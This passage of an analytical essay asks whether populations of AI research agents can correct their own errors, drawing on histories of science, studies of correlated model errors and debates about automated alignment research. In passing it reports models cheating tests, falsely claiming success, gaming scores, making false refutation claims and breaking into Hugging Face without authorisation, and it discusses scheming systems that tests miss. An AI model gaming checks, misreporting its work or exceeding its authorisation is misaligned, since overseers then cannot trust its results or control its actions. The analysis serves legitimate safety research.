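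They also studied weak-to-strong training, the problem that Anthropic's nine agents worked on. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, strong students gained more when their weak teachers made different mistakes than they did. If models become more alike, students may gain less from this training.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of effective numbers. Nine models from seven companies, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli took the most common human label as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so by Kish's formula the nine judges amounted to 2.18 independent ones.

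All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority of nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. With independent errors, that would have happened about once in 5,000 items.

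Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. Removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate, consistent with Kaniovski's theorem that a jury with correlated votes can get worse as it grows. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. The exception was one unstable method that closed more of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple vote on another.

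A newer test shows the same weakness in voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

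All of these figures come from questions with fixed answers, which make errors easy to compare. Errors in judging a research plan or interpreting an odd result may be more or less correlated. The correlation of 0.3 in the worked example is a little below Kohli's 0.39, which was an average over different models. Copies of one model probably have a higher correlation, so 3.3 may be too high an estimate of how many independent researchers a thousand copies make.

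### What happens when agents talk

Agents that share their reasoning might correct one another, or they might just come to agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tried to separate these effects with teams of up to 30 copies of small open models. In one condition, the agents read one another's answers and revised their own. In a second, they reread only their own answers, and in a third, they read answers to other questions.

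On hard multiple-choice questions, the answers of 30 copies of a model that debated one another varied about as much as those of 1.2 independent agents. The copies mostly agreed before the debate began. On maths word problems, the answers of 30 copies that did not see one another's work varied about as much as those of six independent agents, and debate reduced this to 1.8.

Low variety isn't a fault in itself, since thirty agents who all find the right answer also count as one. But debate wasn't more accurate than rereading either. On the maths problems, where a single agent was right only about 10% of the time, debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, and having an agent reread its own answer raised it by 18. The gain seems to have come from a second attempt, and the other agents' answers added nothing measurable. Rereading also used far less computing.

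El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) report more hopeful results in *Physics of Agents*. They simulated 9,600 groups of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. On competition maths problems with two possible answers, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, so the agents differed somewhat in what they knew. With all four models they tested, majorities switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. The researchers also fitted a model of how agents influence one another, and in it an agent with the right answer influenced its neighbours more strongly than an agent with the wrong one did. This may be because a correct argument is easier to defend.

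El and colleagues repeated the exercise with political statements, which have no agreed answer. Groups moved from left to right more often than from right to left, and the agents' opinions grew firmer as they talked. Discussion seems to have strengthened a leaning the models already had. A group of AI researchers may behave more like the maths groups if one of its members can show that an answer is right, and more like the political groups otherwise.

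The two studies are compatible. Bertalanič and Fortuna also saw agents move from wrong to right answers more often than from right to wrong, but agents that just tried again improved about as much. El and colleagues measured the change from the first round to the last, so some of the improvement they found may also have come from repeated attempts.

### Ways to lower the correlation

A larger group cannot get past the ceiling, so an organisation that wants more independent judgement has to reduce ρ. At the correlation Kohli measured, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Halving the correlation would raise that to about 3.5, which is more than any number of judges could reach at the original correlation.

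One way to make copies of a model more independent is to give them different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to decide which speakers in recordings of council meetings were members of the public. Three versions of the classifier received their input in different forms. A majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any version alone. The gain was limited because only 24% to 30% of each version's errors were not shared with another version.

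Changing the wording of the instructions may do less. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, and the panel's effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. The correlation therefore didn't depend on one particular wording. But all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so the test doesn't show what would happen if every judge had different instructions or tools. Different starting directions did keep Anthropic's agents from settling on the same few ideas.

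Mixing models helps somewhat. When Bertalanič and Fortuna built teams from three model families instead of one, the ceiling on the effective number rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on the hard multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the maths problems. Of the changes they tested, only this one raised the ceiling on every task.

The gain for research ideas looks smaller still. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI to read 102 papers in materials science and biology and propose new hypotheses extending each one. They converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For the materials papers, pairs of hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64 on average,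 and pairs from the same model scored 0.72.

Ten hypotheses from one model were as varied, by the Vendi score, as 2.9 completely different ones for the materials papers and 2.6 for the biology papers. Taking the ten from ten different models raised the scores only to 3.6 and 3.1. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models to give answers people prefer pushes them toward consensus, but the experiment did not test this. It also compared models only with other models, and ten human scientists who read the same paper might propose overlapping extensions too, because the paper suggests some of them.

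### Whether human scientists are much more independent

Scientists read the same textbooks, compete for the same grants and follow the same fashions. Most who wrote about ulcers in the 1940s and early 1950s discussed acid and ignored bacteria. The observational studies of hormones shared a bias that more studies of the same kind would not have removed. By Kish's formula, a thousand scientists whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 provide about as much information as ten independent scientists.

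For a rough comparison, groups of ten people drawn from those who labelled the test items in Kohli's data were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people. From these figures, we can use the formula to calculate the correlation between two people's errors and the maximum number of independent people that a group of such people, however large, could be worth.

| Test | Correlation, models | Ceiling, models | Correlation, people | Ceiling, people |
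|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.6 | 0.08 | 12.4 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.8 | 0.12 | 8.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.16 | 6.1 |

People are an estimated two to five times as independent as models, but the true advantage may be smaller. Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. The people were also ordinary annotators, and scientists in one field may be less independent because they have far more training in common.

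Some other evidence favours humans. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, which found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did. Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but argue that the fair comparison is with science as a whole, which has replication, peer review and rivals with a reputation to gain. Those institutions worked slowly or badly in several of the histories above, but they did bring in people with different training, as when geneticists tested the depression genes.

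Even a few people can matter a great deal if their errors are unrelated to the models'. If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.3, going from 10 copies to 1,000 raises the effective number of independent researchers from 2.7 to 3.3. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are independent of the copies' raises it to 4.3. The group gets this benefit only if it gives that person's judgement nearly a quarter of the total weight. In a simple vote among 1,001 researchers, that person would make almost no difference.

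The person's independence may not last if they work with the same models. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis by Hao and colleagues (2026) of 41.3 million research papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. AI use was also associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics scientists studied and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work. The analysis covers many kinds of AI besides language models, and it measures topics, which are only loosely related to errors. But if people come to rely on the same few models for ideas and checks, the correlation between human researchers will rise as well.

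## What the cases have in common and how AI populations differ

Independent checkers were only one of the things that helped human researchers correct their mistakes. Six conditions recur in the histories:

- someone could afford a decisive test
- some of the checkers did not share the error
- finding mistakes brought a reward
- no powerful party gained from the error
- corrections had a route to the work that depended on the false result
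- the field had time to correct the error before it did serious harm

In the table, "late" means that a condition was missing for years and then appeared.

| Case | Affordable decisive test | Independent checkers | Reward for finding mistakes | Free of powerful interests | Route to dependent work | Time before serious harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Yes | Late | No | Yes | Weak | Yes | Many errors found, after decades |
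| Depression genes | Late | Yes | Weak | Yes | Weak | Mostly | Refuted after 16 years, though some work continues |
| Hormone therapy | Late | Late | Weak | No | Strong | No | Corrected, then overcorrected |
| Amyloid hypothesis | No | Yes | Weak | No | Unclear | No | Still disputed |
| Stomach ulcers | Yes | Late | Late | Mostly | Strong | No | Corrected quickly once someone ran the test |
| Smoking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked | No | Scientists agreed long before Congress acted |
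| Bone trials | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Weak | No | Most trials retracted, most reviews unchanged |
| Machine learning | For small experiments | Some | Late | Partly | Weak | Mostly | Fast for some prominent papers |
| Groups of AI agents | When a computer can score the work | Weak | Set by the operator | Unclear | Possible | Yes, so far | Fast on scored tasks, lenient elsewhere |

The ratings are rough, and it is easier to recognise a decisive test after somebody has run it. The amyloid hypothesis may also turn out to be right. Nine cases can't prove that a condition is necessary for correction, but a single correction without it is enough to show that it isn't.

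### What fields could do without

Psychologists and Sato's critics found errors with almost no reward. Stubborn volunteers took the place of incentives, but there were few of them.

Scientists also reached the truth about smoking while a rich industry worked against them. The manufacturer of the hormone pills paid for HERS, the trial that found no benefit to the heart. Companies did most of their damage by keeping the public in doubt about smoking and by paying for the methods that made arrhythmia drugs look good.

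Expensive checks were possible when someone could fund them. No laboratory could have paid for the Women's Health Initiative out of an ordinary grant, but the US government could. A very large effect could make up for the lack of a randomised trial, as it did for smoking.

The fields in the table corrected their errors only when they had a test that could reveal the error and someone whose evidence was free of it. These two conditions are hard to separate, because a test that repeats the error can't settle the question. For example, dozens of observational studies of hormones shared one bias, and randomisation removed it.

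Both conditions together were not enough. Psychologists could have repeated one another's experiments cheaply at any time after Sterling's warning in 1959, and no company stood in their way. Greek officials could have given Lykoudis his trial of 100 patients. Neither group saw much reason to run the test. People also need a reason to run a test, and in these histories it came from a reward, a stubborn individual or a neighbouring discipline with its own doubts.

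Hormone therapy fits the pattern badly in another way, because the correction reached doctors quickly and they applied it too broadly. Channels that spread accurate corrections efficiently spread exaggerated ones just as efficiently.

All the human fields also survived their errors. The delays in correction harmed patients, but researchers could keep working and try again. The histories therefore provide little evidence about errors that make correction impossible.

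### The mechanisms science really has

Scientists usually expect self-correction to work by replicating studies and pooling the results in meta-analyses. In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, the philosopher Felipe Romero (2016) simulated communities that did this with standard statistical methods. Some converged on the correct effect size and others did not, which Romero attributes to differences in their resources, experimenters' biases and publication norms. He concludes that self-correction comes from the interaction between statistical methods and social structure.

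This agrees with the disputed meta-analyses of 5-HTTLPR. Pooling studies does not remove selective reporting (Kvarven, 2019), and statistical methods for adjusting the result can work very well or badly depending on the setting.

Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman think Romero is too pessimistic. In *Self-Correction in Science*, they argue that self-correction is possible if scientists have a norm of seeking the truth and keep developing new methods of inference. Culverhouse's meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR offers some support to both sides, because it used a better method but also needed rival groups to cooperate.

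The psychologists Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe (2021) asked how to tell whether a field corrects itself. They judge that the usual answers, peer review at journals and institutional committees, have been inadequate. They propose looking for observable signs of transparency, meaning that others can see the data and methods, and critical appraisal, meaning that somebody examines them. One reason for their doubts about journals, according to *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place*, is that peer review rarely makes checking accuracy a priority, and journals seldom require enough detail for anyone to do it.

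Sato's case shows why a field needs both openness and scrutiny, because anyone could read his implausible tables but few people examined them. Openness also tends to fail when it is voluntary. According to a presentation hosted by the US National Academies, if transparency is optional, "incentives will always favor those who opt out".

These signs are still difficult to measure. The Center for Open Science describes a framework for assessing research by what researchers and institutions observably do, rather than by citations or journal reputation, but nobody has yet turned its principles into valid measures that work across fields.

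### Where AI researchers have an advantage, and where they don't

Much of what AI agents study is software, so repeating an experiment costs them only the computing. In the earlier example from psychology, tests of 1,000 hypotheses gave 80 positive findings, 45 of them false. If agents repeated every positive finding once with 92% power and kept only those that replicated, they would keep about 32 of the 35 true findings and about 2 of the 45 false ones. The share that is true would rise from 44% to about 93%. Each repeat needs roughly four and a half times as much data as the original, which adds a little over a third to the total cost, an amount a well-funded laboratory could routinely afford.

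The gain depends on the repeats not sharing the original error. If half of the false findings come from a flaw that the repeat shares, such as a faulty safety test, about 24 false findings survive and only 58% of the surviving findings are true. Copies of one model are likely to share such flaws, and the largest training runs are expensive to repeat.

Having other copies check a model's work may still remove one kind of mistake. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in text presented as the model's own and in text from a user. The 14 models often corrected the user's errors but left their own alone, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. If newer models behave similarly, a laboratory could catch more errors by giving each agent's work to a fresh instance as someone else's document. This would not help with a false belief that both instances hold.

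Human scientists have careers to protect. The Association for Psychological Science reports that psychologists' reputations suffered when their studies failed to replicate. A 2021 London School of Economics blog post points out that correcting old work takes time away from new work, and that universities often judge researchers by the quantity of their work. It suggests that journals create a category of article for researchers' criticism of their own work.

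An AI agent has no job to lose, and its operator can reward it for finding mistakes, either with more computing or during training. But agents can still behave as if they had a stake in their results. Some of Anthropic's agents, for example, reran a method to get a better score by luck. Rewarding agents for refuting results may also lead them to make false claims of refutation, as seems to have happened in Hugging Face's challenge.

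Control by a single developer is a more serious problem. The developer may own every member of the population, write their instructions, keep their records and decide which results are released. It also has a commercial interest in concluding that its next model is safe. Tobacco companies never had this much control, since university scientists could publish against them and the Surgeon General could appoint a committee. Geneticists corrected psychiatrists, and microbiologists helped persuade gastroenterologists, without needing anyone's permission. Outsiders can check research done inside one company only if the company gives them access.

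Complete logs should help an operator trace the work that depended on a withdrawn result, but AI agents may also build on unverified results much faster than people do. Suppose each result feeds into *b* new ones per cycle of work, and a check takes *L* cycles. By the time the check exposes an error, the number of later results that depend on it is up to

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*L*

With *b* = 2, that is 6 results if the check takes two cycles and 62 if it takes five. Speeding up agents and checks equally leaves the number unchanged, because *L* stays the same. If only the agents speed up, while checks still wait for a long training run or a human reader, *L* and the number of results both grow. An operator could forbid agents to build on a result until a separate group has repeated it, but this would slow the whole population down.

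### What replaces a generation

Human communities also change because new members replace old ones. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, this replacement is the only way a field can improve, because scientists never change paradigm.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's idea in the life sciences. They identified 12,935 elite researchers, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm to group papers on similar subjects into small subfields, then compared the subfields of the elite researchers who died with matched subfields whose elite researchers had lived.

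After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Among the latter, the number of papers that ended up in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not clearly change.

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They were not necessarily young, so Planck was only partly right about who took over. They addressed the subfield's main questions with newer ideas and mostly did not build on its existing papers, but they did not radically overturn what it believed. They also wrote less in other fields, so their total output stayed the same.

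The stars had seldom kept outsiders away on purpose. Only three of the 452 had sat on a National Institutes of Health grant panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter newcomers. Some barriers remained after a star's death. Where many of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, papers by outsiders did not clearly increase, although this is a correlation and may have other causes. The study covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect is good or bad for society, since a leader who keeps newcomers out may help a young field build on shared methods.

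An AI developer can retire every copy of a model on the same day, which looks like faster turnover than any human field has had. But the successor usually comes from the same company and is trained on similar data, perhaps including examples the old model wrote. Kim and colleagues found that models from one company share more errors than models from different companies. A successor therefore resembles a star scientist's close collaborator more than an outsider, and it also takes over the old model's laboratory.

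A simple calculation shows what turnover can and can't fix. Let *E* be the number of mistaken beliefs that affect a model's research. If its successor inherits a fraction *r* of them and adds *a* new ones, then

next generation's errors = *rE* + *a*

and over many generations the number settles at *a* ÷ (1 − *r*). When *r* is low, a bad start hardly matters. This is the optimistic picture behind the basin of attraction.

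But *r* will differ between errors. Suppose a model starts with 80 errors that its checkers can see and 20 that they can't, perhaps because human approval shaped them during training. Each successor inherits half of the visible errors and all of the hidden ones, then adds 8 new visible errors and 2 new hidden ones.

| Generation | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 20% |
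| 1 | 48 | 22 | 31% |
| 3 | 24 | 26 | 52% |
| 5 | 18 | 30 | 63% |

By the fifth generation, the total number of errors has fallen by half. Visible errors, the only ones the developer can count, have fallen by more than three-quarters, while hidden errors have increased by half. These numbers are invented, but developers could estimate *r* for questions with known answers by checking how many of the old model's mistakes its successor repeats. They could not do this for errors that nobody has recognised.

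AI populations would need a substitute for Azoulay's outsiders. Another developer's models could take over part of the research, with enough computing to pursue their own ideas. A laboratory could also start some groups without access to the shared records, so that established results do not discourage them. Developers can also store a retired model and have it review its successor's work, which human fields cannot do. The retired model would be a weaker researcher, but some of its disagreements might still be useful.

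### Designing institutions for AI researchers

Human scientific institutions changed slowly and largely without a plan, but the people who run AI agents can write the rules, and some have begun to propose them. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws seven principles from research on how groups share resources, reach reliable judgements and organise work. He applies them to AI research and names ways they could go wrong.

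| Principle | Possible rule for AI research | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the work | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' | Superficial reviews, or deals between reviewers |
| Accountable authority | Agents become editors by performing well, and authors can appeal | Conformity, or power gathering in a few hands |
| Separate functions | Reviewers judge whether a claim is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves | Poor coordination between the two |
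| Independent views | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and record their judgements before seeing anyone else's | Slower sharing of useful findings |
| Criticism and correction | Publication is provisional, replications earn credit, and corrections link to later work | Too many challenges, some of them strategic |
| Human direction | People set the goals and limits, and agents choose the methods | Narrow pursuit of whatever is measured |
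| Adaptation | Experiments compare sets of rules, and people revise them | Rules that work alone may clash when combined |

Several of these would supply conditions that human fields lacked. Credit for replication gives agents a reason to look for mistakes. Judging soundness separately from importance would let negative results into the record. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, publishing negative results keeps out more false facts than demanding stronger evidence does.

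Törnberg also notes that reputation works differently when an operator can copy, replace or rename an agent at will, because a discredited agent can return under a new identity. He therefore proposes holding the person or organisation behind the agents responsible and recording which model produced each contribution.

This solution needs several operators. Reviewers from different operators can check one another in an open journal, but one company operates every agent in the plan where Agent N helps to align Agent N+1. The sharing rule has a similar weakness, because a company could earn all the credits it needs with a thousand reviews by copies of one model, while adding very little independent judgement. A single laboratory that adopted these principles would have to create the rivals it lacks, for example by giving an outside group its own budget and the right to publish.

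As an example, Törnberg built MoltJournal, a scientific journal that AI agents use through a software interface. It implements the first five principles in the table. Its rules are in a versioned, machine-readable document, and a public log lists activities and decisions. He designed and runs the journal, which he declares as an interest, and he reports no results from it.

His main proposal is to test institutions by experiment. Historians can't rerun psychology with better incentives and the same psychologists, but an experimenter can give identical populations of agents the same tasks under different rules. For instance, one group might have to review papers to publish while another reviews voluntarily. Experimenters could give both groups papers with known errors and count how many errors each catches. Törnberg would measure separately whether a population does good research and whether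 it stays within the goals people set. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, cooperated effectively on something nobody had authorised.

So far researchers have tested only a few individual rules. One of these, giving agents different starting points, helped in one of Anthropic's two studies but not the other. Transformer Lab's fuller set of institutions still lacks a comparison group.

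Experiments with planted errors would not show how well an institution finds mistakes that its designers share, because the people who plant the errors have to know about them.

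## Whether errors in alignment research would surface in time

Doctors took decades to accept the cause of stomach ulcers, but later patients still benefited when they did. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment is for this reason a poor subject for self-correction. Their argument has five premises:

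1. Automated alignment research has to produce an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Making the estimate involves tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI agents do it.
4. Errors in AI agents' work are likely to be harder to notice than errors in people's work.
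5. Other fields often find such errors through later research or failures in the real world. Alignment has no safe way to do this.

They conclude that AI agents must do these tasks reliably on the first attempt, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to. The agents might also sabotage the work, but the argument does not depend on this.

### Tasks that people judge badly

Leike calls a research task crisp if experts agree on what counts as success, as in checking a proof, and fuzzy if they may not, as in deciding what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors.

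Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system a real chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers measure substitutes, such as how honestly a model answers test questions or how a weaker model behaves when they train it to misbehave. They then have to judge what these results imply for the powerful system. Cardiologists had the same problem with arrhythmia drugs until a large trial counted deaths, but the equivalent trial in alignment would be to release the system.

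Another such task is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming and that all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. As an invented example of what can go wrong, suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming. Each paper's test gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the system is not scheming and 30% of the time if it is. If the tests are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 1 in 59,000.

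Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, a scheming system passes each test as often as a non-scheming one. The same ten results then leave a 9% probability of scheming. Another hundred papers that assume the theory would not reduce that probability further, a limit much like the one in the formula for correlated estimates. In this example, the conclusion would be far too confident even if each paper were correct.

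The links between papers can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once. A developer could have an agent pick out the most important papers to avoid combining so many, but would then be relying on that agent's judgement.

### Why AI errors may be harder to notice

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for their fourth premise:

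- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is taking a test.
- The mistakes of copies of one model overlap more than people's do.
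- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between papers become harder to trace.
- The solutions for very advanced systems may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Only the third of these has been directly measured to any great extent, in the studies of correlated errors. The paper's evidence on current models mostly shows that they often make errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those errors were visible enough to count, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. The human scientists who reviewed the two agent-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues easily rejected both.

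The strange mistakes may even help human reviewers. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so a careful person may catch an error that no person would make, while another copy of the model may miss it. Training on approval is more worrying because it selects for errors that people overlook, and doing the same kind of training more carefully would strengthen that selection.

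Developers who know that AI research is unreliable might trust it less. A thousand AI-written papers might then change their minds no more than ten careful human ones, and the main harm would be slower progress. This protects them only if they lower their trust by roughly the right amount, and a developer racing against rivals has a reason to lower it too little.

### Learning from failure

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note by Charlie Griffin for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains the feedback that alignment research lacks. In some tasks, a researcher can try something, observe the outcome and adjust, and failed attempts are safe. Research on making AI systems more capable is mostly like this. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a hidden bug ruins a training run, the team loses time and tries again, but if a safety assessment has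 a hidden flaw, the team might not get another try.

The main difference between alignment and the earlier histories is that some alignment faults may stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Not every error is like this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people could investigate what had happened and learn from it. Nobody knows how many faults would stay hidden that long, and a dispute about corrigibility depends largely on the answer.

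### A ship tested on a lake

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares AI developers to someone building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test the ship only on a lake, but has to promise the customer that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks and drag, which the builder fixes. Most of the difficulty is in anticipating problems that those tests can't reveal, such as those caused by large waves or salt. If the builder fixed only the faults found on the lake, the ship would pass every test but might still sink at sea.

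For an AI system, the lake is the laboratory, where it is tested before it has much influence or has thought about how to improve itself. The ocean is what comes after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and reflected on why it does what it does. Gillen thinks these changes could bring out goals that earlier tests did not reveal. He compares this to people who discover an ambition only when it comes within reach, or who keep habits that please their parents until they examine them.

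Repairs can make things worse by removing evidence of the underlying problem. The easiest way to stop a bad behaviour is to train the model against examples of it. The behaviour then disappears whether the training removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test. Once the visible problems are gone, researchers have no test failures left to investigate. This is like Peirce's urn with the larger white balls, where more draws make the estimate steadier but no more accurate.

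Gillen considers this route almost certain to fail. He based this estimate on imagining many designs for an intelligent system and listing flaws that every test would miss, and he admits that searching for flaws can exaggerate the risk. His estimate deserves less weight than the ship argument, which assumes only that later conditions differ from the tests in some important way.

A commenter on the post asked Gillen why an AI system could not notice its goals shifting and warn its developers before the change was complete. Gillen agreed that this was possible in some cases but expected many such changes to be too quick. Someone replied that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts long before the break. Gillen accepted the analogy and compared the developers to a pastor who tries to catch the process in time and sometimes succeeds.

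Another commenter suggested going to sea gradually, starting with half an hour on a calm day and studying the readings carefully. Gillen answered that the field lacks the theoretical understanding needed to predict from safe tests what will happen in unsafe conditions. The commenter also expected a nearly aligned system to fix more of its own flaws as it became more capable. Gillen replied that such a system would have no reason to correct the important flaws, because it would still endorse them after reflection.

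He does describe one way the process could end well. The engineers, or their AI agents, might realise that they can't find and fix problems well enough, pause development and look for designs whose beliefs and goals people can read directly. That would also be self-correction, but of the research method, and it would depend on the same people noticing that their clean test results were uninformative.

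### Three ways of judging research

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he does not treat alignment research as one kind of work. Besides normal science and conceptual research, he counts a third kind, which people can check by a single score:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Human record | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable progress, or "number go up" | Whether a clear score improved | The easiest to judge | Reducing how often a model cheats or flatters users |
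| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Fairly strong, weaker where experiments are difficult | Studying how a model's behaviour changes with training |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Weak, with lasting disagreement | Overall strategies, accounts of possible dangers, safety assessments |

Whether Carlsmith would class work as conceptual research depends on how it can be tested, however much original thinking it required. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it would not qualify, because experiments and mathematics could check it.

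He thinks alignment experiments have unusually good conditions for normal science. Researchers can examine and alter a model's internal workings, repeat experiments at computer speed and often use less computing power than capabilities research needs. The fairly quick corrections of the truth-finding probe and sparse autoencoders support him. But his examples of successful fields include biology, where the ulcer and amyloid corrections took decades. A good long-run record doesn't guarantee that a particular error will surface within a year. Measurable progress can also mislead, as when Anthropic's agents raised their scores without solving the problem.

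Carlsmith also answers some of the worries about testing. People often predict cases they have never tested. For example, someone can be confident, before ever handing Bob a butcher knife, that Bob will not stab him with it. But that confidence also draws on long experience of people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could seize power. Carlsmith's reply to the worry about hidden faults is stronger. A test kept out of training can still be used to check the result, so repeated repairs need not hide the problem. Anthropic's August study used such a test, although the test could reveal only the bad behaviours it was designed to measure.

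The two sides partly agree about the hardest task, assessing safety. Carlsmith accepts that this is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different pieces of evidence into one judgement. But he is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher won't take major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. People could then use that researcher to run large numbers of experiments on how to judge the remaining conceptual work.

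Researchers could test whether a method helps people judge work beyond their own expertise. They might, for example, keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties could reproduce the results with the model's help. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, using tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't.

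It would not show whether the method works on questions whose answers no specialist knows. Developers might train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they cannot measure that directly if nobody can judge the harder work. They might also divide a hard question into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues object that most such schemes assume the answers to the parts are easy to combine. But in a safety assessment, those answers are probabilities that depend on one another, as in the ten papers with a shared theory.

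### Correction speed against deployment speed

An invented illustration shows how much timing matters. Suppose a safety assessment contains one serious error. Researchers find such errors at a constant rate, after 36 months on average, and the developer releases the system after 6 months. If *m* is the average time to discovery and *t* is the time before release, then

probability that the error survives until release = *e*^(−*t* ÷ *m*)

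If errors are found at a constant rate and take 36 months to find on average, the probability that an error is still undetected after 6 months is about 0.85. If researchers find errors ten times as fast, the average falls to 3.6 months and the probability falls to about 0.19.

The assumed average of 36 months to find an error is about as long as the slower of the two alignment corrections took. Even if the average were 12 months, the error would have a 61% chance of surviving for six months. An assessment may also contain several errors. If it contains five, and researchers find each one independently at ten times the original rate, there is a 65% chance that at least one will survive that long.

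A developer could also reduce the probability to 0.19 by checking at the original rate for 60 months. If AI agents speed up development as much as checking, the benefit of faster checking disappears, because a system released after 18 days instead of 6 months again has a 0.85 chance of carrying the error. Greenblatt's Basin of Good Deference also depends on checking keeping up with development, since each generation must find the important mistakes before it hands the work on. Carlsmith therefore thinks that restraint in building more capable systems would remain extremely important even if alignment research were automated.

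The most important thing the formula leaves out is that some errors may be invisible to every test in use, so more of the same testing would never find them. For a system released after 6 months, the table compares a case in which researchers can find every error with one in which a fifth of errors are invisible to the tests.

| Speed of finding errors | Error survives, if tests can reveal every error | Error survives, if a fifth are invisible |
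|---|---|---|
| Original rate | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 100 times as fast | Almost 0 | 0.20 |

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessment contains an error, and six months of checking finds nothing. At the original rate of checking, the chance should fall only to 46%. At ten times that rate, it should fall to 16% if tests can reveal every error, but only to 26% if they cannot reveal a fifth of them. In the second case, no increase in speed can bring it below about 17%. A different kind of test could reveal those errors, as genome-wide data did for the depression genes, but new kinds of test do not arrive at a steady rate.

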